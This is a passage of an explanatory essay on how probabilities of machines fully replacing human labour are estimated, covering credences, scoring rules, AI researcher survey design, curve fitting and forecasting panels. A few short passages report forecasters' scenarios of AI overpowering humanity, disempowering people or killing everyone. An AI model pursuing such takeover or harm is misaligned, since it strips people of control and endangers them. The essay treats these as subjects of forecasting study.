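# Putting a probability on machines fully replacing human labour: how the figures are produced and defended

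## What the probability refers to

Full automation of human labour is a hypothetical condition in which machines do all, or nearly all, of the work people do now. It has not happened, and there are no records of other civilisations that would show how often it does. Many people have still estimated its probability. AI researchers answer surveys about it, and economists and professional forecasters discuss it on panels. Others reason from the history of earlier technologies, lists of occupations, economic models or step-by-step scenarios. The estimates range from a few per cent to near certainty.

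A good deal of that spread comes from people answering different questions, though some of it is real disagreement. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The pooled answer reached even odds in 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming people at every task, and in 2116 when it was about every occupation. One person's figures can also differ without conflicting, because they refer to different events. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20% to an "intelligence explosion" that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

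### Degrees of belief

A probability for something that will happen once or never is a credence, a person's degree of belief, rather than a frequency. The classic betting analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, treats a credence as a price. Someone with a credence of 30% in full automation by 2100 regards 30p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it happens, and would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

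The analysis fits this subject imperfectly. Many people have no single price. They might buy at 10p and sell only at 60p, so a range describes their opinion better than a point does. The prize can also change in value if the event occurs. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, when the money would have been useless. A ticket on full automation is less absurd, but nobody knows what a pound would buy in an economy without wages. The usual solution is to ask only what price someone considers fair, with no bet placed.

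Credences also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives 20% to full automation before 2050 and 20% to its arriving between 2050 and 2100, but only 30% to its arriving before 2100. If she trades tickets that pay £1 at prices matching her credences, an opponent can buy the "before 2100" ticket from her for 30p and sell her the other two for 40p in total. The payouts cancel, so the opponent keeps 10p whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and anyone whose credences obey the rules of probability is safe from it.

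Of those rules, this subject relies most on the one for conditional probability. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A supposing B is true, and the probability that both are true is P(B) × P(A given B). Someone who learns for certain that B is true, and learns nothing else, should change her credence in A to her earlier conditional probability of A given B.

### Scoring a forecast

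A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Even professionals can be badly calibrated. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

Brier's remedy was a score that penalises misplaced confidence. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. In Brier's worked example it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who cannot tell one day from another, and who honestly answers 30% every time, scores 0.7² = 0.49 on each wet day and 0.3² = 0.09 on each dry one, an average of 0.21. Answering 20% every time would score 0.22, 50% would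 score 0.25, and 0% would score 0.30. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so the scores in the paper are double these.) The forecasters' actual predictions scored 0.095 on this scale, better than any constant answer, because they could to some extent tell wet days from dry ones.

In general, if a forecaster's real credence is q and she announces p, she expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is zero only when p equals q, so announcing a number higher or lower than her real credence raises her expected penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

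None of this helps directly with a forecast for 2100, which nobody can score until then and which will provide only one data point. Scores of this kind can only test the same people or methods on questions that close sooner.

### The curve behind a date

Most forecasts of automation concern dates. In full, such a forecast is a cumulative curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event has happened by then. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives three points on the pooled curve for the survey question about tasks: 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The probability takes sixteen years to rise from 20% to 50%, and another sixty-three to reach 80%. Adamczewski advises against quoting the median year alone because it leaves out this spread.

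A curve may also level off below 100%. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that full automation never comes, her curve levels off at 70%, and the missing 30% is her never-mass. She cannot name a year when her probability will reach 90%, but Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for one. They then fitted each person's three answers with a gamma distribution, which always rises to 100% eventually, so the fitted curve omits any never-mass the respondent had in mind.

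### Three events under one name

"Machines replace human labour" can mean at least three things.

Feasibility means that machines could be built to do every task or occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. Proving it would require showing, for each occupation, a machine that beats the human worker on quality and full cost. A single occupation without such a machine would leave feasibility unproven. The evidence will also be partly hypothetical. For the individual tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if a top laboratory could implement it within a year if it chose to, so a task can count as feasible even if no laboratory has implemented it.

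Labour replacement means that machines actually do almost all paid work, so that human paid hours fall close to zero. This is the easiest of the three to check because national statistical offices already measure hours worked. A fall to, say, 1% of today's level while goods and services are still produced would be hard to miss. A slump in which hours and output both collapse would not count.

Under role replacement, machines also take over unpaid and governing roles such as caring, deciding and ruling. Time-use diaries could show who looks after children and the old. Power is harder to observe, because people may keep the titles of judge and minister long after they have stopped making the decisions. A better test than titles would be whether humans can still overturn a machine's decision, and sometimes do. Some writers think this loss of power matters most. In *Maybe job displacement is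 an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles suggests asking which jobs, such as those in politics or infrastructure, humanity should keep because of the power that goes with them. That question hardly arises if the only worry is individuals losing their wages.

An event cannot be more probable than something it requires. The probability that machines will do almost all paid work because they are better and cheaper at it therefore cannot exceed the probability that they will be able to, and it may be lower, since they might be able to and still not do it. People easily break this rule. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. The median was 10%, even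 though this is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it. The group's answers were incoherent, although no individual's need have been, because different people answered the two questions.

The "if" in that rule matters because the three events need not come in order. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, a 2023 online dialogue, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed at a sequence: AI first becomes able to do nearly all remote work, then to overpower humanity, then to do nearly all work of any kind, and only later actually does that work. On that view, AI could take control while people still did physical jobs such as bricklaying. Paid hours could also dwindle before machines can do everything, if people grow rich enough to stop working and leave a few things undone. Anyone who treats the three events as a fixed sequence is making an assumption, though a reasonable one for most purposes,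 and should say so.

### What a stated figure has to specify

To interpret the probability, a reader first needs to know what event it refers to and which work that event covers. One forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. The forecast has a clear threshold and deadline, but it is unclear which jobs count as knowledge work. A commenter there pointed out that a plumber needs a great deal of knowledge and also has to do physical work, such as climbing under the house.

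Forecasts also differ in their threshold, the share of work that machines must be able to do. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu said the date for an AI remote worker depends on whether it must do most of what can be done remotely or "literally everything". Looser thresholds are common. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the changing views of well-known forecasters under one definition, that "most purely cognitive labor is automatable" at better quality, speed and cost than humans can manage. "Most" and "purely cognitive" each exclude much of the labour that the title's "all" includes, and the post describes the shared definition as a bit of a stretch for some of the people on the chart.

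The deadline needs stating even when it seems obvious. A probability for "ever" includes the chance that full replacement happens after 2100, which a probability for "by 2100" excludes. Someone who expects slow progress but no permanent barrier could place most of her probability after 2100.

Conditions in a question also change what the probability refers to, but they are easier to miss. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when answering the question about tasks, but not when answering the one about occupations. An answer to the task question is therefore a conditional probability. An unconditional one would also have to account for the chance that a war or collapse stops research.

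Finally, a report has to make clear what its percentage refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts on AI, and its report at first presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The institute restored the wording of the original question after a reader's critique, as recorded in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panellists would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. This is a forecast of how the panel will vote, and an expert could make it while being nearly sure that most panellists will not pick the rapid scenario.

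Forecasters can agree on the exact event and still disagree about when it will happen. In *AI Timelines*, Habryka, Cotra and colleagues first agreed to forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. The three forecasters' median waiting times were still 4, 13 and 40 years, a tenfold gap that came from their views of the technology.

### If humans die out

Paid human hours would also fall to zero if everyone died. If a pandemic killed everyone and the factories stood idle, no one would call that replacement. It is less clear whether the word would apply if AI systems killed everyone and went on running the mines and power stations themselves. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, discusses such "self-sufficient AI", which could keep growing its own population after the last human death. Cotra thinks it is nearly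 imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come.

Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that joblessness and extinction have a common cause. Capable agents with their own goals would outcompete people as workers, and also as investors, strategists and persuaders. Grace finds it hard to imagine humans who are unemployable but can still compete in politics. She allows that either outcome could happen without the other. AI that cared about people in the right way could leave them jobless but safe, and a very competent system could exterminate everyone before unemployment became an issue.

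The choice of convention can shift a figure noticeably. In the survey's general wording, the mean probability of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was 16%, and the median was 5%. Even that wording combines two different outcomes, since people who survive without power have undergone something closer to role replacement. It is cleaner to state the probability of extinction separately and to count labour replacement only if it happens while there are still people who could have done the work. Replacement would still count if extinction came later.

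### Splitting the probability into factors

With the events apart, the probability of labour replacement by some year T breaks into a product:

P(labour replacement by T) = P(feasible by T) × P(allowed and adopted by T, given feasible) × P(no lasting demand for human work by T, given both)

This applies the rule for conditional probabilities twice. The factors need not be independent, because each one is conditional on the ones before it.

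The feasibility factor covers what machines could do, which depends on engineering and cost. The adoption factor covers whether machines that could do the work are actually used for it, which depends on law, liability, capital, building enough robots, and reorganising firms. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* describes that reorganisation as the last and slowest of four phases, one that takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering. The adoption factor also includes the possibility of a permanent ban, or of extinction after feasibility but before adoption.

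The demand factor concerns whether people will keep paying for work because a human does it. Feasibility does not cover this, because the survey's definitions deliberately exclude work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Capable and widely used machines could therefore coexist with a large human workforce. The word "lasting" excludes demand that continues for some years but fades before T.

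Two mistakes are easy to make with this formula. The first is counting the same obstacle twice. People's reluctance to face a robot judge, for example, may be treated as the source of a law, which lowers the adoption factor, or as a preference for human judges, which lowers the demand factor, but a forecaster has to count it in only one. The second is ignoring when feasibility arrives. "Adopted by 2100, given feasible by 2100" combines futures in which feasibility came in 2035 with futures in which it came in 2098, leaving only two years for adoption. Anyone who moves the expected date of feasibility earlier should normally raise the adoption factor as well.

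The product also leaves out replacement by unusual routes, such as a rich society that stops working before machines can do everything. For "almost all" paid work, the omitted probability is small if "feasible" and "replacement" use the same threshold, such as 99% of hours.

### One forecaster, four answers

Ana is a hypothetical forecaster, and her numbers are invented. She thinks there is a 10% chance of a disruption this century severe enough to wreck scientific research. She puts the chance that fully replacing human labour will be feasible by 2100 at 88% if there is no such disruption and 8% if there is. She counts extinction separately, and she assumes that machines will not take over caring and governing before they take over paid work. Four people ask her whether machines will replace us.

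| The question as put to Ana | Her answer |
|---|---|
| If science continues undisrupted, will machines be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2100? | 88% |
| Will machines do almost all paid work by 2100? | 24% |
| Will machines ever do almost all paid work? | 36% |
| Will machines also do the caring, deciding and ruling by 2100? | 8% |

The 88% is her conditional belief. To get 24%, she first drops the condition, so feasibility by 2100 becomes 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 8% = 80%. She puts adoption by 2100 at 60% given feasibility, and the end of demand for human work at 50% given both, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24%. With no deadline, she raises feasibility to 90% and adoption to 80% and keeps the end of demand at 50%, which gives 36%. For the last question, she thinks one in three of the futures with labour replacement by 2100 will also have reached role replacement by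 then, and a third of 24% is 8%.

Her curve for labour replacement therefore levels off at 36%, which leaves a 64% probability that full replacement never happens. Of those 64 points, 10 are for machines never becoming good enough, 18 are for people never allowing or adopting them, or not surviving to do so, and 36 are for people continuing to want other people to do some work.

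## Surveys of AI researchers

Ana made up her 88% for feasibility. Someone who wants a figure with evidence behind it can start with surveys of AI researchers. The longest series of such surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run four times since 2016 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the timing figures for that round.

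Two of the survey's questions concern full automation. One asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asks about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), defined as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents saw the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" with both definitions.

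The last two columns of the table give the year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50%.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

In the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023 it used six venues, which did not notably affect the answers, according to Grace and colleagues. The questions stayed nearly identical from 2016 to 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in the forecast dates over that period probably reflect changes of opinion. Comparisons with other surveys are less reliable. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*,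 reported a median forecast of a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, but they used a different questionnaire and selected experts differently. Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of HLMI in a 2019 survey, and AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) against comparing much of that survey's data with the main series.

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts first gave the 2022 date as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. The date moved thirteen years earlier over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Grace and colleagues also asked in both 2022 and 2023 when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks. The dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The difference is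 partly because a date less than ten years away cannot move thirteen years earlier, but it also suggests that researchers do not hold their distant dates very firmly.

For occupations, the date given for a 90% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) changed most. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the median answers from the first round: a 10% chance of FAOL after 50 years, 50% after 100 and 90% after 200. In 2023 the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. The 10% date moved three years earlier, from 2066 to 2063, while the 90% date moved 93 years earlier, from 2216 to 2123.

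### Who answers

The response rate has halved over the series. For the latest round, Portfolio reports, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The views of those who did not reply could change the average a great deal. The researchers who answered one version of the 2023 question put the chance of FAOL within fifty years at 25% on average. If the other 85% of those invited would have said 10%, the average for the whole group would be about 12%.

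According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts took some sensible precautions. It obscured the topic in its invitations, offered payments, sent many reminders, and individually messaged every author it could contact. Obscuring the topic prevents people who find speculation about the far future silly from declining the invitation for that reason, though they can still give up once they see the questions.

The known biases in these surveys could make the dates too early or too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, which would make the dates too early. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Leaders of those companies tend to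 expect faster progress than other experts do, so if their staff share that view, having too few of them in the sample makes the dates too late. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest, so a different mix of countries would have changed the headline date.

Grace and colleagues also point out that the respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. They may not know one another's opinions well either. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% of 671 respondents answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". Yet among those who named a year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, the 15th percentile was 7 years away and the 85th percentile was 50 years away.

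### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

Grace and colleagues put every timing question in two forms and randomly assigned each respondent to one of them. Respondents given the fixed-years form estimated a probability for each year listed, while those given the fixed-probabilities form estimated the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. A consistent person would describe the same curve either way, but the medians of the raw 2023 answers, which Adamczewski tabulated, do not look like one curve.

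| Question | HLMI, median answer | FAOL, median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

In the FAOL column, people who named years (the fixed-probabilities group) put the 10% point at 40 years and the 50% point at 70. A straight line between those points gives 23% at 50 years. People asked directly for the probability at 50 years (the fixed-years group) typically gave 10%, though their mean was about 25% because a minority gave high figures (the 85th percentile was 60%). The effect is just as clear for HLMI. The pooled answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and within 34 years for the fixed-years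 group.

Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. One possible cause of the difference is that the fixed-probabilities form gives respondents no natural way to express doubt that full automation will ever come. In the fixed-years form, they can do so by writing low probabilities.

The belief that some jobs are permanently safe from automation cannot fully explain the gap between the two question forms, because the same gap appears for jobs that few respondents think are permanently safe. For retail salespeople, the median answer in the fixed-years form was a 50% chance of full automatability by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities form, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier. Some respondents may be influenced by the numbers in the question, treating ten years as "soon" and fifty as "eventually". A follow-up survey could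 give each respondent both forms a week apart, point out any contradiction, and record which answer they keep.

The change between 2022 and 2023 looks real despite this noise, because even the longer of the two 2023 estimates of the time until HLMI, 34 years, is shorter than the pooled 2022 estimate of 37 years.

### Tasks and occupations

The difference between the task question and the occupation question is larger and harder to excuse. An occupation is a complicated task or a bundle of simpler ones, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, or nearly every one. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet its 50% date was later than HLMI's by 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest round. As with the two extinction questions, different people answered each version.

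Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several candidates. One is that the HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, includes the condition that science continues without major disruption. The raw averages allow a rough check. For a twenty-year horizon, the mean probability was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. On the assumption most favourable to this explanation, that disruption would rule out full automation, the condition could explain the whole difference only if the chance of no disruption were about 12.3 / 34.7, or 35%. Researchers would therefore have to think major disruption to science within twenty years was 65% likely. A few may believe that, but it seems implausible as the average view. Adding the condition to half of the FAOL questionnaires would show how much it contributes.

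The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They therefore already had a hard case in mind, while people answering the HLMI question had not gone through these steps, and some may have read "every task" as something closer to "tasks in general". If this is the explanation, the gap should shrink when the FAOL question comes first, or when HLMI respondents begin by naming the hardest task they can think of.

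Another suggestion is that respondents think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The write-in answers offer little support for this. Of the occupations named as last to be automated, the largest group (91 answers) was in computing and mathematics, the category closest to the respondents' own work. The sciences followed with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and the arts and media with 39. Some healthcare work is physical, but building and repair trades are not in the top five. A direct test would be to ask both questions about remote work only and see whether the gap closes.

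Finally, some respondents may have overlooked the instruction about feasibility and answered the FAOL question as though it concerned adoption, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy where machines have already replaced workers. A survey could test this by asking a third group explicitly about adoption. If that group's dates matched the FAOL dates, the misreading would probably explain the FAOL answers, but if they were much later, the FAOL respondents had probably understood the question.

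The blogger thezvi concludes in *AI Impacts Survey* that the contrast between the HLMI and FAOL dates makes no sense, that the HLMI date is roughly what researchers think, and that the FAOL date is useful only for comparison with other years. That may be hasty, because the inconsistency shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one. People who have just worked through several real occupations may have thought harder than people reacting to the phrase "every task". Adamczewski mentions another possibility, that expert opinion on this subject is "undefined or unstable", in which case researchers have no settled belief for a better question to uncover.

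Readers mostly see the HLMI date without the FAOL date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplies only three points. The longest horizon in the fixed-years questions is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, and "in 20 years" means a different calendar year in each round. To combine the question forms or compare rounds, an analyst needs a full curve for each respondent.

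Two numbers fix each of the gamma curves that Grace and colleagues used: one sets its shape and the other stretches it along the time axis. With two numbers to adjust, the curve can pass exactly through two of a respondent's points but not, in general, through all three. The computer therefore looks for the least bad compromise, and a "loss function" defines what counts as bad. The team chose the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities p and the fitted ones p̂:

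L = Σ (p − p̂)²

This rule treats a miss of a given size as equally serious wherever it occurs. Adamczewski shows why that is a mistake. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The respondent had allowed one chance in ten of a longer wait, and the curve left about one in five thousand. Under squared error this costs no more than fitting 60% to someone who said 50%. Adamczewski prefers the log loss:

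L = −Σ [p ln p̂ + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)]

Under this rule, the first error adds about 26 times as much loss as the second, compared with a perfect fit. Squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the respondents Adamczewski examined, always at the 10% or 90% point.

Adamczewski refitted the data with the log loss, and also with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The pooled result barely changed in either case, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. Bad fits still matter when estimating what a particular respondent thinks about the distant future.

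### Pooling the curves

The next step, combining the individual forecasts, has a much larger effect. For each year, Grace and colleagues averaged all the individual probabilities. Averaging the years instead would not give a useful estimate. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, a few entered such enormous numbers that the mean wait was 784,000 years.

Statisticians also use the median, which is the middle answer, and the geometric mean of odds. If two people say 1% and 10%, their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean is the square root of the product of those odds, about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. The first two rows of the table show this pair and a second pair, both from Adamczewski. With only two people, the median is the same as the mean, so the last two rows add a third person who says 60%.

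| Individual answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10% and 60% | 23.7% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 0.1%, 10% and 60% | 23.4% | 10% | 5.2% |

The difference between 1% and 0.1% is a factor of ten, and someone who says 0.1% may have strong reasons. But if the lowest of three answers changes from 1% to 0.1%, the mean barely changes and the median stays the same. The geometric mean of odds changes a lot, which is an advantage if the extreme answer reflects knowledge and a drawback if it reflects overconfidence.

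The geometric mean of odds doesn't work for this survey because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the pooled figure zero regardless of the other answers. An analyst can avoid this by raising very low answers to a minimum and lowering very high ones to a matching maximum, but the result then depends mainly on the limits chosen. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives about the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with limits at roughly 10% and 90%. Using those limits amounts to distrusting every more extreme answer, although the survey explicitly asked for the 10% and 90% points.

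The choice between the mean and the median matters most when opinion is split. For the years 2080 and 2100, the fitted probabilities of full automation of labour (FAOL) cluster near zero and near 100%. If 51 of 100 researchers say 2% and 49 say 98%, the mean is 49% and the median is 2%. If two researchers then switch from 2% to 98%, the mean rises to 51% and the median to 98%. The median can therefore make a divided profession look confident. The mean describes such a group better, although hardly anyone in it holds the mean opinion.

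By 2500 most of the fitted FAOL curves are close to 100%, but a minority remain low and pull down the mean. As a result, the pooled FAOL curve, which reaches 20% in 2051, does not reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski's preferred analysis combines the task and occupation answers with equal weight, uses the flexible curves and takes the median. It gives a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Much of the steepness of that rise comes from using the median. Adamczewski reports moderate confidence in combining the two questions, but very low confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean. Adamczewski most firmly defends the change to showing how much individuals disagree. The middle half of the individual probabilities runs from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The narrow band around the pooled curve in charts from earlier rounds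 showed only how precisely the survey measures the average. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

The 2023 survey therefore gives quite different probabilities of feasibility by 2100, depending on the curve used. The pooled HLMI curve and Adamczewski's combined curve both give a little under 80%. The pooled FAOL curve gives a little under 50%, and the latest round's FAOL date of 2098 would raise that to just over 50%. All these figures are extrapolations for the half of the respondents who answered in the fixed-years form, because the furthest year they were asked about was 2073.

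### The chance that it never happens

Extrapolation distorts the results most when the question has no deadline. The flexible curves in Adamczewski's version end at 100%, as gamma curves do, so the pooled curve must also approach 100%, regardless of whether respondents think machines will ever fully replace human labour.

A made-up respondent shows how little the data constrain the long run. She gives the median answers from the fixed-years form of the FAOL question: 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. One gamma curve that fits her well is F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/94)e^(−t/94), where t is the number of years from the survey. Another curve climbs faster but levels off at 20%. (It is a gamma curve with shape 3 and a scale of 18.7 years, multiplied by 0.2.)

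| Years from the survey | Her answer | Curve that ends at 100% | Curve that ends at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | not asked | 29% | 18% |
| 200 | not asked | 63% | 20% |
| 500 | not asked | 97% | 20% |

Two different curves can match every answer a researcher gives in a survey, even though full automation is virtually certain within a few centuries on one and will probably never happen on the other. The standard method always picks the first kind of curve, so the near-certainty about the distant future comes from that choice rather than from the researcher's answers.

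The raw answers imply that respondents who gave an average probability of 25% for full automation of labour (FAOL) within fifty years must, on average, give at least 25% for its ever happening. Anyone in the fixed-probabilities group who named a year for a 90% chance implied a probability of at least 90%, but the form gave doubters no natural way to object. The mean wait for the 90% point was about a million years, and some of the people who typed very large numbers may have meant "never".

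There is little direct evidence of how much probability AI researchers put on full replacement never happening. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026, in which four people (3.9%) said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot be achieved. The poll defined AGI as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained human, which is a lower bar than performing every occupation. The 3.9% also includes only people who rule AGI out, so it would leave out a researcher who thinks there is a 40% chance that it never happens.

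A survey could measure never-mass with one extra question: "What is the probability that machines will never be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people?" It would have to say whether "never" includes futures in which humanity dies out or science collapses first. Respondents would then give dates on the supposition that the event does happen. If n is a person's never-mass and G(t) is the curve fitted to those conditional dates, her full curve is

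F(t) = (1 − n) × G(t)

and it levels off at 1 − n. Someone with a never-mass of 30% who thinks that, if full automation comes, there is an 80% chance of its coming by 2100 would have a probability of 0.7 × 80% = 56% for that year. Existing questionnaires would need only a small repair. The fixed-probabilities form could offer "the chance never gets that high" beside each blank. A respondent who named years for 10% and 50% but ticked that box for 90% would reveal a ceiling somewhere from 50% up to 90%.

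The pooling rule would then matter even more than it does now. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 0%, 10% and 80% that machines never fully replace human labour, so that their curves level off at 100%, 90% and 20%. The mean of the three curves levels off at 70% and the median at 90%. The geometric mean of odds goes to 100%, because the first researcher is certain that full replacement will eventually happen.

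## Panels of economists and skilled forecasters

A panel has fewer respondents than the AI Impacts survey, but they answer more questions, often over repeated rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Members of the public and a group of unusually accurate forecasters answer alongside them.

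In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again asked its panel how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 panellists had also answered nine months earlier. Among them, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the skilled forecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these averages compare the same people, a new mix of respondents cannot explain the rises, though it could explain part of any change between two rounds of the AI Impacts survey.

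Panellists also write down their reasons, which came to 1.7 million words in LEAP's first three waves. The Forecasting Research Institute uses some of this text to write new questions. For instance, it asked panellists to list AI's cognitive limitations and turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave.

Some panels choose members for their past accuracy. "Superforecasters" are mostly people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a good reason to listen to them about next year, but it gives little evidence of how well they can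 forecast 2100.

Finally, researchers can describe a future in detail and ask a panel what would follow from it. This separates beliefs about what machines will be able to do from beliefs about how that would affect human work. A forecast of a single date for full automation combines the two.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to separate the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. When respondents gave contradictory answers, the team wrote back and invited them to revise.

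Few experts completed the survey because it asked so much of them. Of the 4,866 invited, 147 finished, about 3%, and the team then removed some who did not fit its criteria. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent, but this could not supply the views of eminent economists who did not take part. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates.

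Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outdoes every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

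The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match to reality. The table shows each group's average.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
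| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, close to the economists' figure. These figures may already be out of date, because LEAP's members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability in February 2026 than this study's respondents had.

### Labour force participation in 2050
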